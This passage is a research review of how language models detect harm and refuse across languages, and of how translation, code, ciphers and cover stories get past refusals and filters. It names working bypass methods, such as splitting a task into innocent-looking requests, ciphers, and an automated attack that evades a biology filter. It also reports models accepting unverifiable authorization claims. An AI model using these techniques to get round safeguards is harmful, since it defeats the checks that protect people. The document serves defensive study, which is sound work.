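Kompella and Mahajan (2026) provide the best evidence that a model can recognize harm and still not refuse, in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages, using harmful requests and matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In a middle layer, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The refusal direction, measured in the model's output, was nearly at right angles to them.

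The researchers then added the harmfulness direction at every step as the model wrote its answer. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Adding the harmfulness direction in a single step had no lasting effect, because the change faded within about two layers.

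Kompella and Mahajan's measurements show that Sarvam-30B detected harm in Indian-language requests, but less strongly than in English. The difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and strengthening this signal restored many refusals. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the gap between languages "is not a detection failure". Sarvam-30B also reasons mostly in English before answering in an Indian language, which may help it recognize harm that another model would miss.

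Much of the disagreement is about what counts as recognition. Aziz and colleagues say that a model represents harm if a classifier can read it from the activations, even when the signal is too weak to produce a refusal. Balani and Panda also require the classifier to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that sounds similar. A model can pass the first test in Swahili and do much worse on the second. Aziz and colleagues' conclusion is also more cautious than their title. They conclude only that a complete absence of information about harmfulness cannot explain many of the failures.

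The amount of training data explains some of the remaining differences. Sarvam-30B was built for the Indian languages it was tested in, and its harmfulness signal was weaker there but still clear. Results in Swahili were mixed and depended on the model and the test. In Amharic and Yoruba, the signal was close to chance in at least one demanding test. With a signal that weak, lowering the threshold would mostly make the model refuse harmless requests. Developers would first need to improve how well the model processes the language or represents harm.

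The score that falls in low-resource languages probably combines harmfulness and refusal, so it is harder to tell which of them weakens. Aziz and colleagues measured their harmfulness direction at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly encode refusal. In Llama, Aziz and colleagues used layer 10. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in that model are most alike around layer 12 and separate clearly only in late layers.

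Ifebi and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the later markers. If harmfulness simply fed into refusal, languages with a stronger harmfulness signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The correlation between the two was positive in Qwen (r = 0.53) but negative in Llama (r = −0.68) and Aya (r = −0.79), so a single chain from detection to refusal doesn't fit all three models.

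### Translation compared with code

Translation usually weakens the harmfulness signal but leaves it readable, whereas the code prompts that Chua and colleagues measured left both the harmfulness and refusal signals close to their levels for harmless requests. Wang, Aziz and Ifebi and their colleagues studied translation in some of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The measurements are not directly comparable, however. Chua and colleagues examined only code prompts that had succeeded, and successful jailbreaks would tend to have weaker signals under any disguise. Aziz and colleagues averaged over all harmful requests, including those the models refused. Wang and colleagues' plots offer a fairer comparison because they show the successful translated requests separately. Those requests lay between the harmful and harmless groups. Still, the studies used different layers and harmless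 prompts.

None of these studies measured harmfulness and refusal for both translated and code requests in the same experiment. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a filter that reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The filter classified requests correctly 86.2% of the time on average across 53 natural languages and 73.1% across 20 ciphers, which rewrite English with simple rules such as shifting each letter. The model's activations for a sentence were also much more similar to those for its translation than to those for its encoded version.

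This supports the idea that harm is easier to detect in a request after translation than after a change of notation, but ciphers differ from code. Verma and colleagues also tested requests rewritten as lists, stacks and strings in Python. Their filter classifies requests as harmful or harmless and does not measure refusal separately, so it can't show whether code and translation weaken refusal in the same way.

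A classifier trained on English can still pick out most harmful requests in French or Hindi, even when they are mixed with harmless ones that sound dangerous. But it finds very few in Amharic, where a translated harmful request may appear almost as harmless in the model's internal measurements as one written in code.

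## Trials of new training and filters

New training and filters can test explanations of why disguises work, provided that the model still answers harmless requests and keeps its other abilities. Success against disguises outside the training data is stronger evidence, because memorization can't explain it. Most recent trials concern translation, and few report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

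### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

Small models refuse many harmful requests in English that they answer in Swahili. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* describes a way to carry the English refusals over to other languages.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the request in the target language, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the target language. The student receives only the request in the target language. For an answer of $L$ tokens, training minimizes

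$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\,D\big(p_S^{(t)}\,\|\,p_T^{(t)}\big)$$

where $p_S^{(t)}$ and $p_T^{(t)}$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The weight $w_t$ is largest where the teacher is confident about a token and the student gives it a low probability. Tokens that express a refusal or a safety judgement tend to get higher weights. Developers need translated requests for this training, but no example answers.

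The researchers used training requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested ten languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests with translations checked by native speakers. Llama 3 8B's attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although neither language was in the new training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on written answers to the same training requests left the Swahili rate at 50.8%. The drop to 4.1% suggests that Llama could already process Swahili well enough to recognize most of the harmful requests.

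The gains depended on what the teacher received. When the researchers replaced the English version and the reasoning instruction with a ready-made refusal, an average of 11.6% of attacks on Llama succeeded, instead of 2.0%. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test also fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. The researchers suspect the student had learned a shortcut.

The results for Qwen3 8B are harder to interpret because the judge counted invalid answers as successful attacks. The model's attack success rate in Swahili fell only from 94.9% to 67.6% after training, but 61.0% of the trained model's answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe. In one published example, the model identified the request as harmful in its English reasoning and then wrote nonsense in Swahili. The paper doesn't separate invalid from unsafe answers for the original model, so it's unclear how much safer the model became.

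### Detecting harm where languages share a meaning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for a layer where a model's activations depend more on what a request means than on its language. At each layer, they calculated the silhouette score described earlier in two ways, first grouping translations of the same request together and then grouping requests by language. They chose the layer

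$$l^*=\arg\max_l\big(S_l^{\text{meaning}}-S_l^{\text{language}}\big)$$

at which the meaning score exceeds the language score by the most. In seven models, this layer lay between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 14 of 32.

Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harm from the activations at this layer. When it flags a request, the software adds a short note telling the model that the request is harmful and should be refused. They fine-tuned the model to act on the note. The training data covered only English, Chinese and Korean.

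On MultiJail, the method cut Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate in Swahili from 56% to 13%, while six other training methods left it between 44% and 57%. Its advantage was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut the Swahili rate from 46% to 8% and the best of the other methods cut it to 19%. On HarmBench requests translated into Bengali, two of the other methods did slightly better, with a rate of 15% compared with 17% for this method.

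Moving the classifier from the shared-meaning layer to the final layer raised Llama's average attack success rate across both test sets from 2.8% to 8.0%, which was worse than the best standard method's 4.4%. This supports the idea that information about harm carries over between languages more easily in the middle of the network than at the end.

The method still depends on how well the model understands the language. Among Qwen2.5 models, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test and then levelled off. A curve fitted this pattern closely ($R^2=0.988$), but it had three adjustable constants and the paper lists only six models in the series. The Swahili results also rely on GPT-4o's labels, which matched human labels 80% of the time in Swahili and at least 95% of the time in the other nine languages.

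Yang and colleagues also tested requests written partly in emoji, which change the notation as well as the words. Training at the shared-meaning layer cut the attack success rate from 29% to 3% when the emoji closely matched the original words, and from 33% to 11% when readers had to infer the meaning. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the rates to 4% and 10%, and another standard method cut them to 3% and 4%, so training at the shared-meaning layer gave no clear advantage against this disguise.

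### Changing a small set of shared neurons

*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one of the numbers produced by a model's feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. For each of six languages, the researchers selected the 5,000 neurons that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. They called the neurons that appeared in all six sets the safety kernel, which contained 0.12% of the neurons examined in Qwen3 8B and 0.15% of those in Llama 3.1 8B.

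Setting the kernel's values to zero raised Qwen3's average attack success rate from 16.4% to 69.1%, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 17.6%. The results for Llama were similar. Refusals in several languages therefore depend on some of the same neurons, which fits the earlier finding that models use nearly the same refusal direction across languages.

Xie and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with safe answers in several languages, changing only the kernel's outputs. This lowered Qwen3's attack success rate to 7.5%. Doing the same with an equally small set of neurons chosen from English alone lowered the rate to 8.3%, so most of the benefit didn't require neurons shared by all six languages.

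The repair also worked in Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, which the researchers hadn't used to find the kernel. The average rate across these five fell from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama, but only from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen3. The main text doesn't list the languages used for fine-tuning, so they may include some of these five. Some figures for competing defences also look wrong. For example, one defence has identical results for Llama on two test sets, to two decimal places in every language.

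### Comparing the language repairs

The table gives average attack success rates on MultiJail and scores on a general knowledge test. The averages for self-distillation and LASA cover ten languages, and the average for Safety Kernel covers six.

| Repair and model | Attack success: original | Attack success: ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success: repair | Knowledge score: original → repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
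| Self-distillation, Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 48.2% → 48.2% |
| LASA, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0% | 7.3% | 1.7% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| Safety Kernel, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 67.8% → 67.0% |

Attacks succeeded slightly more often after an update restricted to the safety kernel than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the restricted update preserved more of the model's ability. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3's score on multilingual mathematics problems from 56.0% to 44.4%, while the restricted update raised it to 58.0%.

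Attack success rates from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same model and requests. Before any repair, Qwen2.5 7B's rate on MultiJail in Swahili was 99.1% in the self-distillation study and 56% in Yang and colleagues' LASA study. A likely reason is that the self-distillation study counted invalid answers as successful attacks, while the LASA judge could label answers only "safe" or "unsafe".

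None of the three papers reports an over-refusal rate. A knowledge test can't replace one, because exam questions rarely sound dangerous. Classifiers trained on English already struggle to separate harmful requests in Swahili from harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a repair could lower the attack success rate by refusing both. Models recalibrated with a few examples, by contrast, were tested for over-refusal and refused 12.7% of everyday harmless requests.

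The papers also offer little evidence about other disguises, because apart from the emoji test they measured success only on translated requests. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in Javanese might still answer one that comes with a cover story.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to detect cover stories by separating what a user wants from how the user presents it. Their theory resembles competing objectives. A model answers when

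$$\omega(F)^{\top}(r-b)>U$$

where $r$ lists the rewards of doing the task, $b$ lists the penalties, and $U$ is a threshold. The framing $F$ changes only the weights $\omega$. In an invented example, a task scores +3 for usefulness and −5 for danger, and the threshold is 0. With weights of 0.5 each, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a cover story changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 0.6 and the model answers, although the task is just as dangerous as before.

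This equation is an assumption, so the researchers needed a way to find goals and framings in real activations. They had GPT-4.1 write requests with the same goal in different framings, and requests with different goals in the same framing, for a total of 6,269 prompts. Without changing the model itself, they then trained a small network to turn its activations into two lists of numbers, one that is similar for prompts that share a goal and one that is similar for prompts that share a framing.

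The separation was only partial. In Llama 3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, but the goal still explained 18%. The goal list showed a clearer separation, with the goal explaining 37% of the variation and the framing 18%.

Their detector, FrameShield, compares a prompt's framing list with those of about 1,200 benign prompts and flags the prompt if its list is unusual enough. On the new collection, the version that used example prompts to choose its layer was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, was 59% to 75% accurate.

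A second test gives a less favourable picture. It used the automated-rewriting jailbreaks from which the researchers had built their collection. FrameShield was more accurate than JBShield on three of four models, but it did no better on any of them by the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of jailbreaks caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of jailbreaks missed. On Mistral 7B, FrameShield had an accuracy of 92% but an F1 score of only 0.64, compared with 0.88 for JBShield. A score of 0.64 means that false alarms and missed jailbreaks together outnumbered the jailbreaks caught.

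FrameShield sets its threshold so that about 5% of the benign reference prompts would exceed it. The rate could be higher for honest users who write long explanations or fiction, because the detector responds to unusual framing rather than harm. It doesn't depend on a particular harmful goal, which should help with new topics, but it also can't distinguish a novelist from someone pretending to be one. FrameShield's main tests don't cover translation, JSON or code. HARC, which strengthens refusal where a model detects harm, nearly stopped attacks that used persuasion or nested fiction but had little effect on those that used code.

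### Reasoning about a written policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model the rules directly instead of leaving it to infer them from examples. Yuan and colleagues describe a written policy for each kind of sensitive request. To create training examples, developers add the policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it. A second model, which also has the policy, removes unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leave the policy out of the request, so the trained model has to recall the rules.

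In principle, this could help against all three disguises, since a rule against dangerous instructions applies in any language or notation. But it is weak against framing, as the two prompts mentioned earlier show. Both asked o3 for the same information, but in its published reasoning o3 applied the policy only to the more suggestive one. It treated the neutral version, whose wording concealed why the policy might apply, as a technical calculation. Extra reasoning time also failed to stop attackers who could freely reword their requests.

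The self-distillation experiments provide indirect evidence about translation. In one version, the teacher received the instruction to reason in English but not the English request. The student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. This cut the average attack success rate from 21.7% to 11.6% in Qwen3 8B and from 21.2% to 8.0% in Llama 3 8B. Reasoning in a well-trained language seems to help, though the instruction did not include a written policy. The training also lowered Llama's knowledge score from 48.2% to 34.6%, while Qwen3's rose slightly.

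Neither experiment included JSON or code. Reasoning could help with these formats if the model can think in ordinary prose before it fills in a schema. Testing this would require comparing models with and without policy training on the same formatted requests.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 builds on deliberative alignment but makes the model's response depend less on the user's apparent intent. The first stage teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safe alternatives. The second stage uses the reward described earlier, helpfulness multiplied by safety. Offering a good alternative counts as helpful when the model can't do what the user asked.

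Suppose, as an invented example, that a request has a possible dangerous use and each response earns its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A full answer is very helpful but clearly unsafe, so it earns 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal earns 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a useful high-level answer earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The high-level answer earns the most whether or not the user is honest. But this depends on the safety grade, because if the grader gave the full answer 0.7 for safety, it would earn 0.7 and training would favour it.

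OpenAI also changed the policy behind the grades. The policy on illegal activity used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. However, the model should refuse even high-level information to a user who openly states a plan to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sorted by apparent intent (benign, malicious or unclear), and collected four answers to each. Safe-completion training made answers safer when intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. It also made the remaining failures less severe and the safe answers more helpful.

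This would be expected if refusal training relied too heavily on wording. However, the experiment didn't compare the same requests with and without a cover story, so it doesn't show how much of the effect of framing disappeared. The helpfulness score rose overall. Over-refusal would lower that score, but the score doesn't give the share of harmless requests refused. The safety-related prompts also don't measure abilities such as mathematics. The same grading could in principle apply to answers in Swahili or code if the grader can understand them, but the experiment didn't test those disguises separately.

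### Filtering requests and answers

A filter can protect a model without retraining it. An input filter checks a request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Either can be a classifier, another language model or a comparison with known examples. The model keeps its abilities, but each false alarm leaves an honest user without an answer.

Input and output filters suit different disguises. An input filter has only the user's stated reason for asking, while an output filter can check the answer for dangerous detail that must appear whatever reason the user gave. Both must be able to process the language and notation they check. Some input filters, including Latent Guard and FrameShield, use the model's own activations, so they don't need a separate system to read the text.

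Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a simpler input filter that matches requests in any language to known English jailbreaks. The "codebook" contains 13,811 English prompts. A multilingual embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For a new request $x$, the filter calculates

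$$s(x)=\max_{c\in C} f(x)\cdot c$$

where $f(x)$ is the request's list and $C$ contains the lists for the known jailbreaks. It blocks the request if the highest similarity reaches a set threshold.

The researchers tested English prompts and their translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The second column gives the range across languages with the threshold set to allow at most 1% false alarms. The last column gives the average reduction in successful jailbreaks across three target models.

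| Test set | Harmful prompts caught | Fewer successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the codebook's source dataset | 20.1–25.6% | 96.2% |
| Other prompts with standard attack wording | 78.5–91.9% | 50.0% |
| JailbreakBench, with varied harmful requests | 14.0–23.0% | 43.7% |
| Aegis 2.0, with the most varied unsafe content | 3.3–6.4% | 18.6% |

The 96.2% reduction probably comes from a less strict threshold, since it seems inconsistent with a filter that catches only about a quarter of harmful prompts. In another test on the same set, the full codebook caught 98% of harmful English prompts but flagged 80% of the harmless ones. For translated prompts, it caught 70–91% of the harmful ones and flagged 29–55% of the harmless ones. A smaller codebook reduced false alarms but missed more attacks.

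On the two varied test sets, the filter was poor at separating harmful from harmless prompts, and it did about as poorly in English as after translation. Its main weakness was that it recognized requests resembling its examples but missed unfamiliar ones. The three translated languages are all widely used online, so the results may not extend to languages less common there, such as Hausa or Amharic. The researchers did not test JSON or code separately.

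Having a model check its own answers doesn't always make it safer. The self-distillation study tested a defence in which the model judges whether its answer is harmful. With Llama 3 8B, this cut the attack success rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 14.3% but raised it from 2.5% to 14.6% in English and from 10.8% to 42.5% in Thai. A filter that only blocked harmful answers could not cause these increases. The extra check may have produced invalid replies, which the study counted as successful attacks, or changed the answers in some other way.

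## Reports from deployed systems

Most of the controlled studies used small open models. Commercial systems are larger, and their developers add system prompts, filters and monitoring that outside researchers can't inspect. Most evidence about how these systems handle disguised requests comes from the developers' reports. The rest comes from outside testers and records of real conversations.

### Harmful requests in seven languages

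When developers release a major model, they often publish a system card, which describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers harmful requests on 16 subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic tested the model without a system prompt through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, and also with the system prompt from claude.ai, its chat site. Neither setting included the separate filters that protect the public version.

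| Fable 5.1 test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all subjects: harmless answer | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Child safety: harmless answer | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Suicide and self-harm: harmless answer | 99.30% | 100% |
| Disordered eating: harmless answer | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Conversations about child safety: appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% |
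| Harmless requests, all subjects: refusal | 0% | 0.34% |

The system prompt cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5.3% to 0.5%, with very few extra refusals. A company that builds on the API without writing its own safety instructions therefore offers a less safe product than claude.ai. Anthropic graded strictly, counting some answers as harmful for their practical detail even though they discouraged drug use, so the 5.3% cannot be compared with attack success rates from other studies.

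Anthropic gives one figure for all seven languages, which could hide differences between them. If each language supplied the same number of requests, an overall rate of 5.33% could mean 37% in one language and zero in the other six. With the claude.ai system prompt, the same calculation gives a maximum of 3.3% in any one language. The seven languages also don't include Zulu, Swahili or Amharic, where other studies found much larger gaps.

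### Requests with a respectable purpose

The conversation tests are more relevant to framing. Anthropic's experts write a persona, aims and tactics for an imaginary user, and an older Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. The experts read the transcripts and judged Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) to be somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role play in another recent model, Claude Opus 5.

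Anthropic describes these failures as "not pervasive" but gives no rate. The finding agrees with Franco's experiment, in which persuasive prompts worked more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. In a separate automated audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Some of the purposes may have been sincere. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on single harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, acknowledges that the line between reducing harm and enabling drug use is hard to draw. Anthropic's solution on claude.ai was a system prompt that forbids specifics such as doses, even when the user presents the request as harm reduction, but allows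 information that could save a life in the moment. The model can apply this rule without judging whether the user is honest.

Anthropic's new test for covert influence campaigns includes requests that look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code or structuring data. Of the conversation tests, it comes closest to disguising a request as a different task. But the simulated users gradually reveal their deceptive aims, and Anthropic did not pair these conversations with undisguised versions of the same requests, so the results can't show how much the coding or data work affected the model's responses.

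### How much work a jailbreak takes

The most detailed figures on the effort needed for a jailbreak come from tests involving cyberattacks, which Anthropic guards against with extra filters. AISI and several private companies tested either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.8, behind nearly the same safeguards. Some of the companies later tested Fable 5.1. The testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most or all tasks of a given kind.

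| Testers and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks |
| AISI, Fable 5 | About two more days | Some malicious multi-step work, but no reliable way to complete long tasks |
| Public bounty, Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for simpler tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
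| Trajectory Labs, Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | One browser attack, plus several simpler tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use |

AISI found its first jailbreak within hours, while participants in the public bounty, which pays for jailbreaks, found only two in about 1,000 hours. But AISI's first jailbreak obtained answers to single questions, whereas bounty participants had to make the model carry out a whole task. AISI also used automated methods, while the participants had no API access and couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. In its statement to Anthropic, AISI warned that the time its jailbreaks took doesn't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because the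 testing was brief and AISI had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

A bounty that pays only for success gives people little reason to report near misses or to keep attacking a difficult target. When nobody succeeded in the private contest, Anthropic continued it as paid hourly work, partly to keep people involved.

Public jailbreaks are a weaker test than new ones. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks. AISI did get such answers with a jailbreak it developed, so the partner's result probably reflects how well Anthropic had defended against known jailbreaks.

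The tests of Fable 5.1 also show how hard it is to detect a purpose that the user never states. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and they never told Fable 5.1 the overall aim. The filters blocked requests that stated that aim. Six of the ten attempts produced no working attack, and the other four relied on a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic considers the individual requests permitted and expects that weaker models could have produced similar material unaided.

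A model can catch some split requests by considering the conversation as a whole. Anthropic's reviewers saw Mythos 5 refuse later parts of an influence campaign because of what the earlier parts added up to. This can't work if the user starts a new conversation for each part, unless the developer links them. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, handle context across conversations better than before.

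The effort a jailbreak takes also depends on the subject, as AISI's earlier tests showed, because developers protect some subjects more than others. The extra filters on Fable 5 cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, among other subjects, but for drugs and eating disorders Anthropic emphasizes the effect of the system prompt. So a long search for a cyber jailbreak is poor evidence of how long it would take to get forbidden advice on drugs.

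### Scores on known jailbreaks

OpenAI tests its models by combining forbidden requests with known jailbreaks. For GPT-5.2, it adapted the StrongREJECT test described earlier and removed examples that all its models, including GPT-4o, had handled safely. The remaining examples distinguish between models better but make each one look less safe. For example, if all the models handle 800 of 1,000 examples safely and a new model fails on 20 of the other 200, it scores 90% on the reduced test but would have scored 98% on the full one. OpenAI also traced some of one GPT-5.2 version's apparent failures to grader errors.

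GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods, and its safety overview says the improvement extends to longer tasks. But a single score doesn't show whether translation, format changes or framing caused the remaining failures, or whether training helped equally against each.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to jailbreak tests, since the developer chooses the requests and how to disguise them. Developers' results are also hard to compare when these choices differ. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which assesses models from several developers, calls existing safety evaluations "fragmented".

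### Whether jailbroken answers are still good

A jailbreak is more dangerous if the model's answers stay accurate. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured that accuracy with 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty, from experts at the British and American government institutes, and from published research. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. The rest used methods such as role play, inserted instructions and machine-optimized suffixes.

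The researchers applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice biology questions and tried ten ways of prompting the model to reason. They kept the best score for each jailbreak and benchmark, as an attacker with time to experiment would. Jailbreaks lowered the scores of more capable models less. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

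Role play and inserted instructions lowered Haiku 4.5's scores considerably, but reduced the more capable models' performance by less than 10%. Complex ciphers still caused larger losses, which shrank more gradually as models improved. In a sample of transcripts, accuracy correlated strongly with how well the model decoded the request ($r=0.793$).

Jailbreaks also damaged reasoning more than recall. Averaged across models, performance fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Multiple-choice tests may understate the loss because a model can guess. With four options, a model that normally scores 80% would still score about 25% if it understood nothing, a loss of 69% rather than 100%. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over several steps, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training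 fell by 40% on average.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed biology filter, using 25 harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. Some complex ciphers got through more than half the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third. The main exception was an automated attack that evaded the filter 92–100% of the time and reduced performance by less than 5%.

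This collection over-represents jailbreaks that worked, because bounty participants and expert testers submit their successes. Many of the jailbreaks targeted safeguards against biological weapons. The average loss across the 28 jailbreaks therefore reflects strong attacks, mostly ciphers, and is a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary user translates a request or invents a reason for it.

### Evidence from real conversations

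Conversation logs contain requests written by users rather than researchers. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. ChatGPT had written code in 82,843 of 837,989 conversations, about 10%. The researchers removed the code, checked the language of the remaining text, and identified only 34,478 of these conversations as English.

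More than half of the coding conversations therefore seem to involve another language. Code and non-English text often occur together in ordinary use, although safety experiments usually test them separately. The combination also causes errors in automatic labelling. WildChat's own labels counted 48,391 of the coding conversations as English, about 40% more than the later check found.

These logs can't provide an attack success rate. Khanmohammadi and colleagues selected conversations in which ChatGPT had produced code, which leaves out any where it refused and wrote none. They mainly looked for bugs and security flaws in the code, and they analysed users' intentions only in English conversations, where they could check the results themselves. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

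Companies have newer logs, but their monitors influence which conversations they examine. To test how Fable 5.1's filters treat searches for software flaws, Anthropic sampled real conversations that its monitors had flagged, so the sample excluded any request the monitors missed. Suppose users send 100 plain harmful requests and 100 disguised ones, and a monitor detects 90 of the plain ones but only 10 of the disguised ones. Disguised requests would make up 10% of the detected cases, although they were half of all harmful requests.

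### Which safeguard stopped the request

A deployed system can stop a harmful request in several places. With Fable 5, a small classifier reads the model's activations and passes suspicious conversations to a second, larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block them. The model itself may also refuse. If the model refuses a share $r$ of disguised requests and the filters stop a share $f$ of the rest, the share that gets through is

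$$(1-r)(1-f)$$

Suppose that one system's model refuses 90% of harmful requests ($r=0.9$) and its filters block 90% of the rest ($f=0.9$), while another system has $r=0.2$ and $f=0.9875$. Both let through 1% of harmful requests. But if an attacker finds a way around the filters, the first system answers 10% and the second 80%. An outsider who sees only the overall result can't tell these systems apart, or tell whether a disguise failed because the model recognized the harm.

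Anthropic has an automated attacker that can try a task for up to 400 turns and backtrack when blocked. It completed 73% of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Since Fable 5 is the most capable of the three, its stronger filters probably account for much of the drop, but the models also differ in training. Tests with and without each layer would help separate these effects. On most interfaces, a request that Fable 5's filters flag goes to Opus 4.8 instead, so the attacker loses the stronger model's help but may still get an answer.

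Results can change even when the model stays the same. Fable 5's share of harmless answers on claude.ai rose from 98.51% in Anthropic's June card to 99.54% in its September card, while its API score was 96.94% in both. The rise probably comes from changes to the system prompt or to the way Anthropic ran the test. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company also reduced how often Fable 5 blocked biology requests by about 85%, to cut false alarms. Anthropic continued to block riskier work in fields such as virology. By November it had released another version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the June and September results come from systems that it has since updated.
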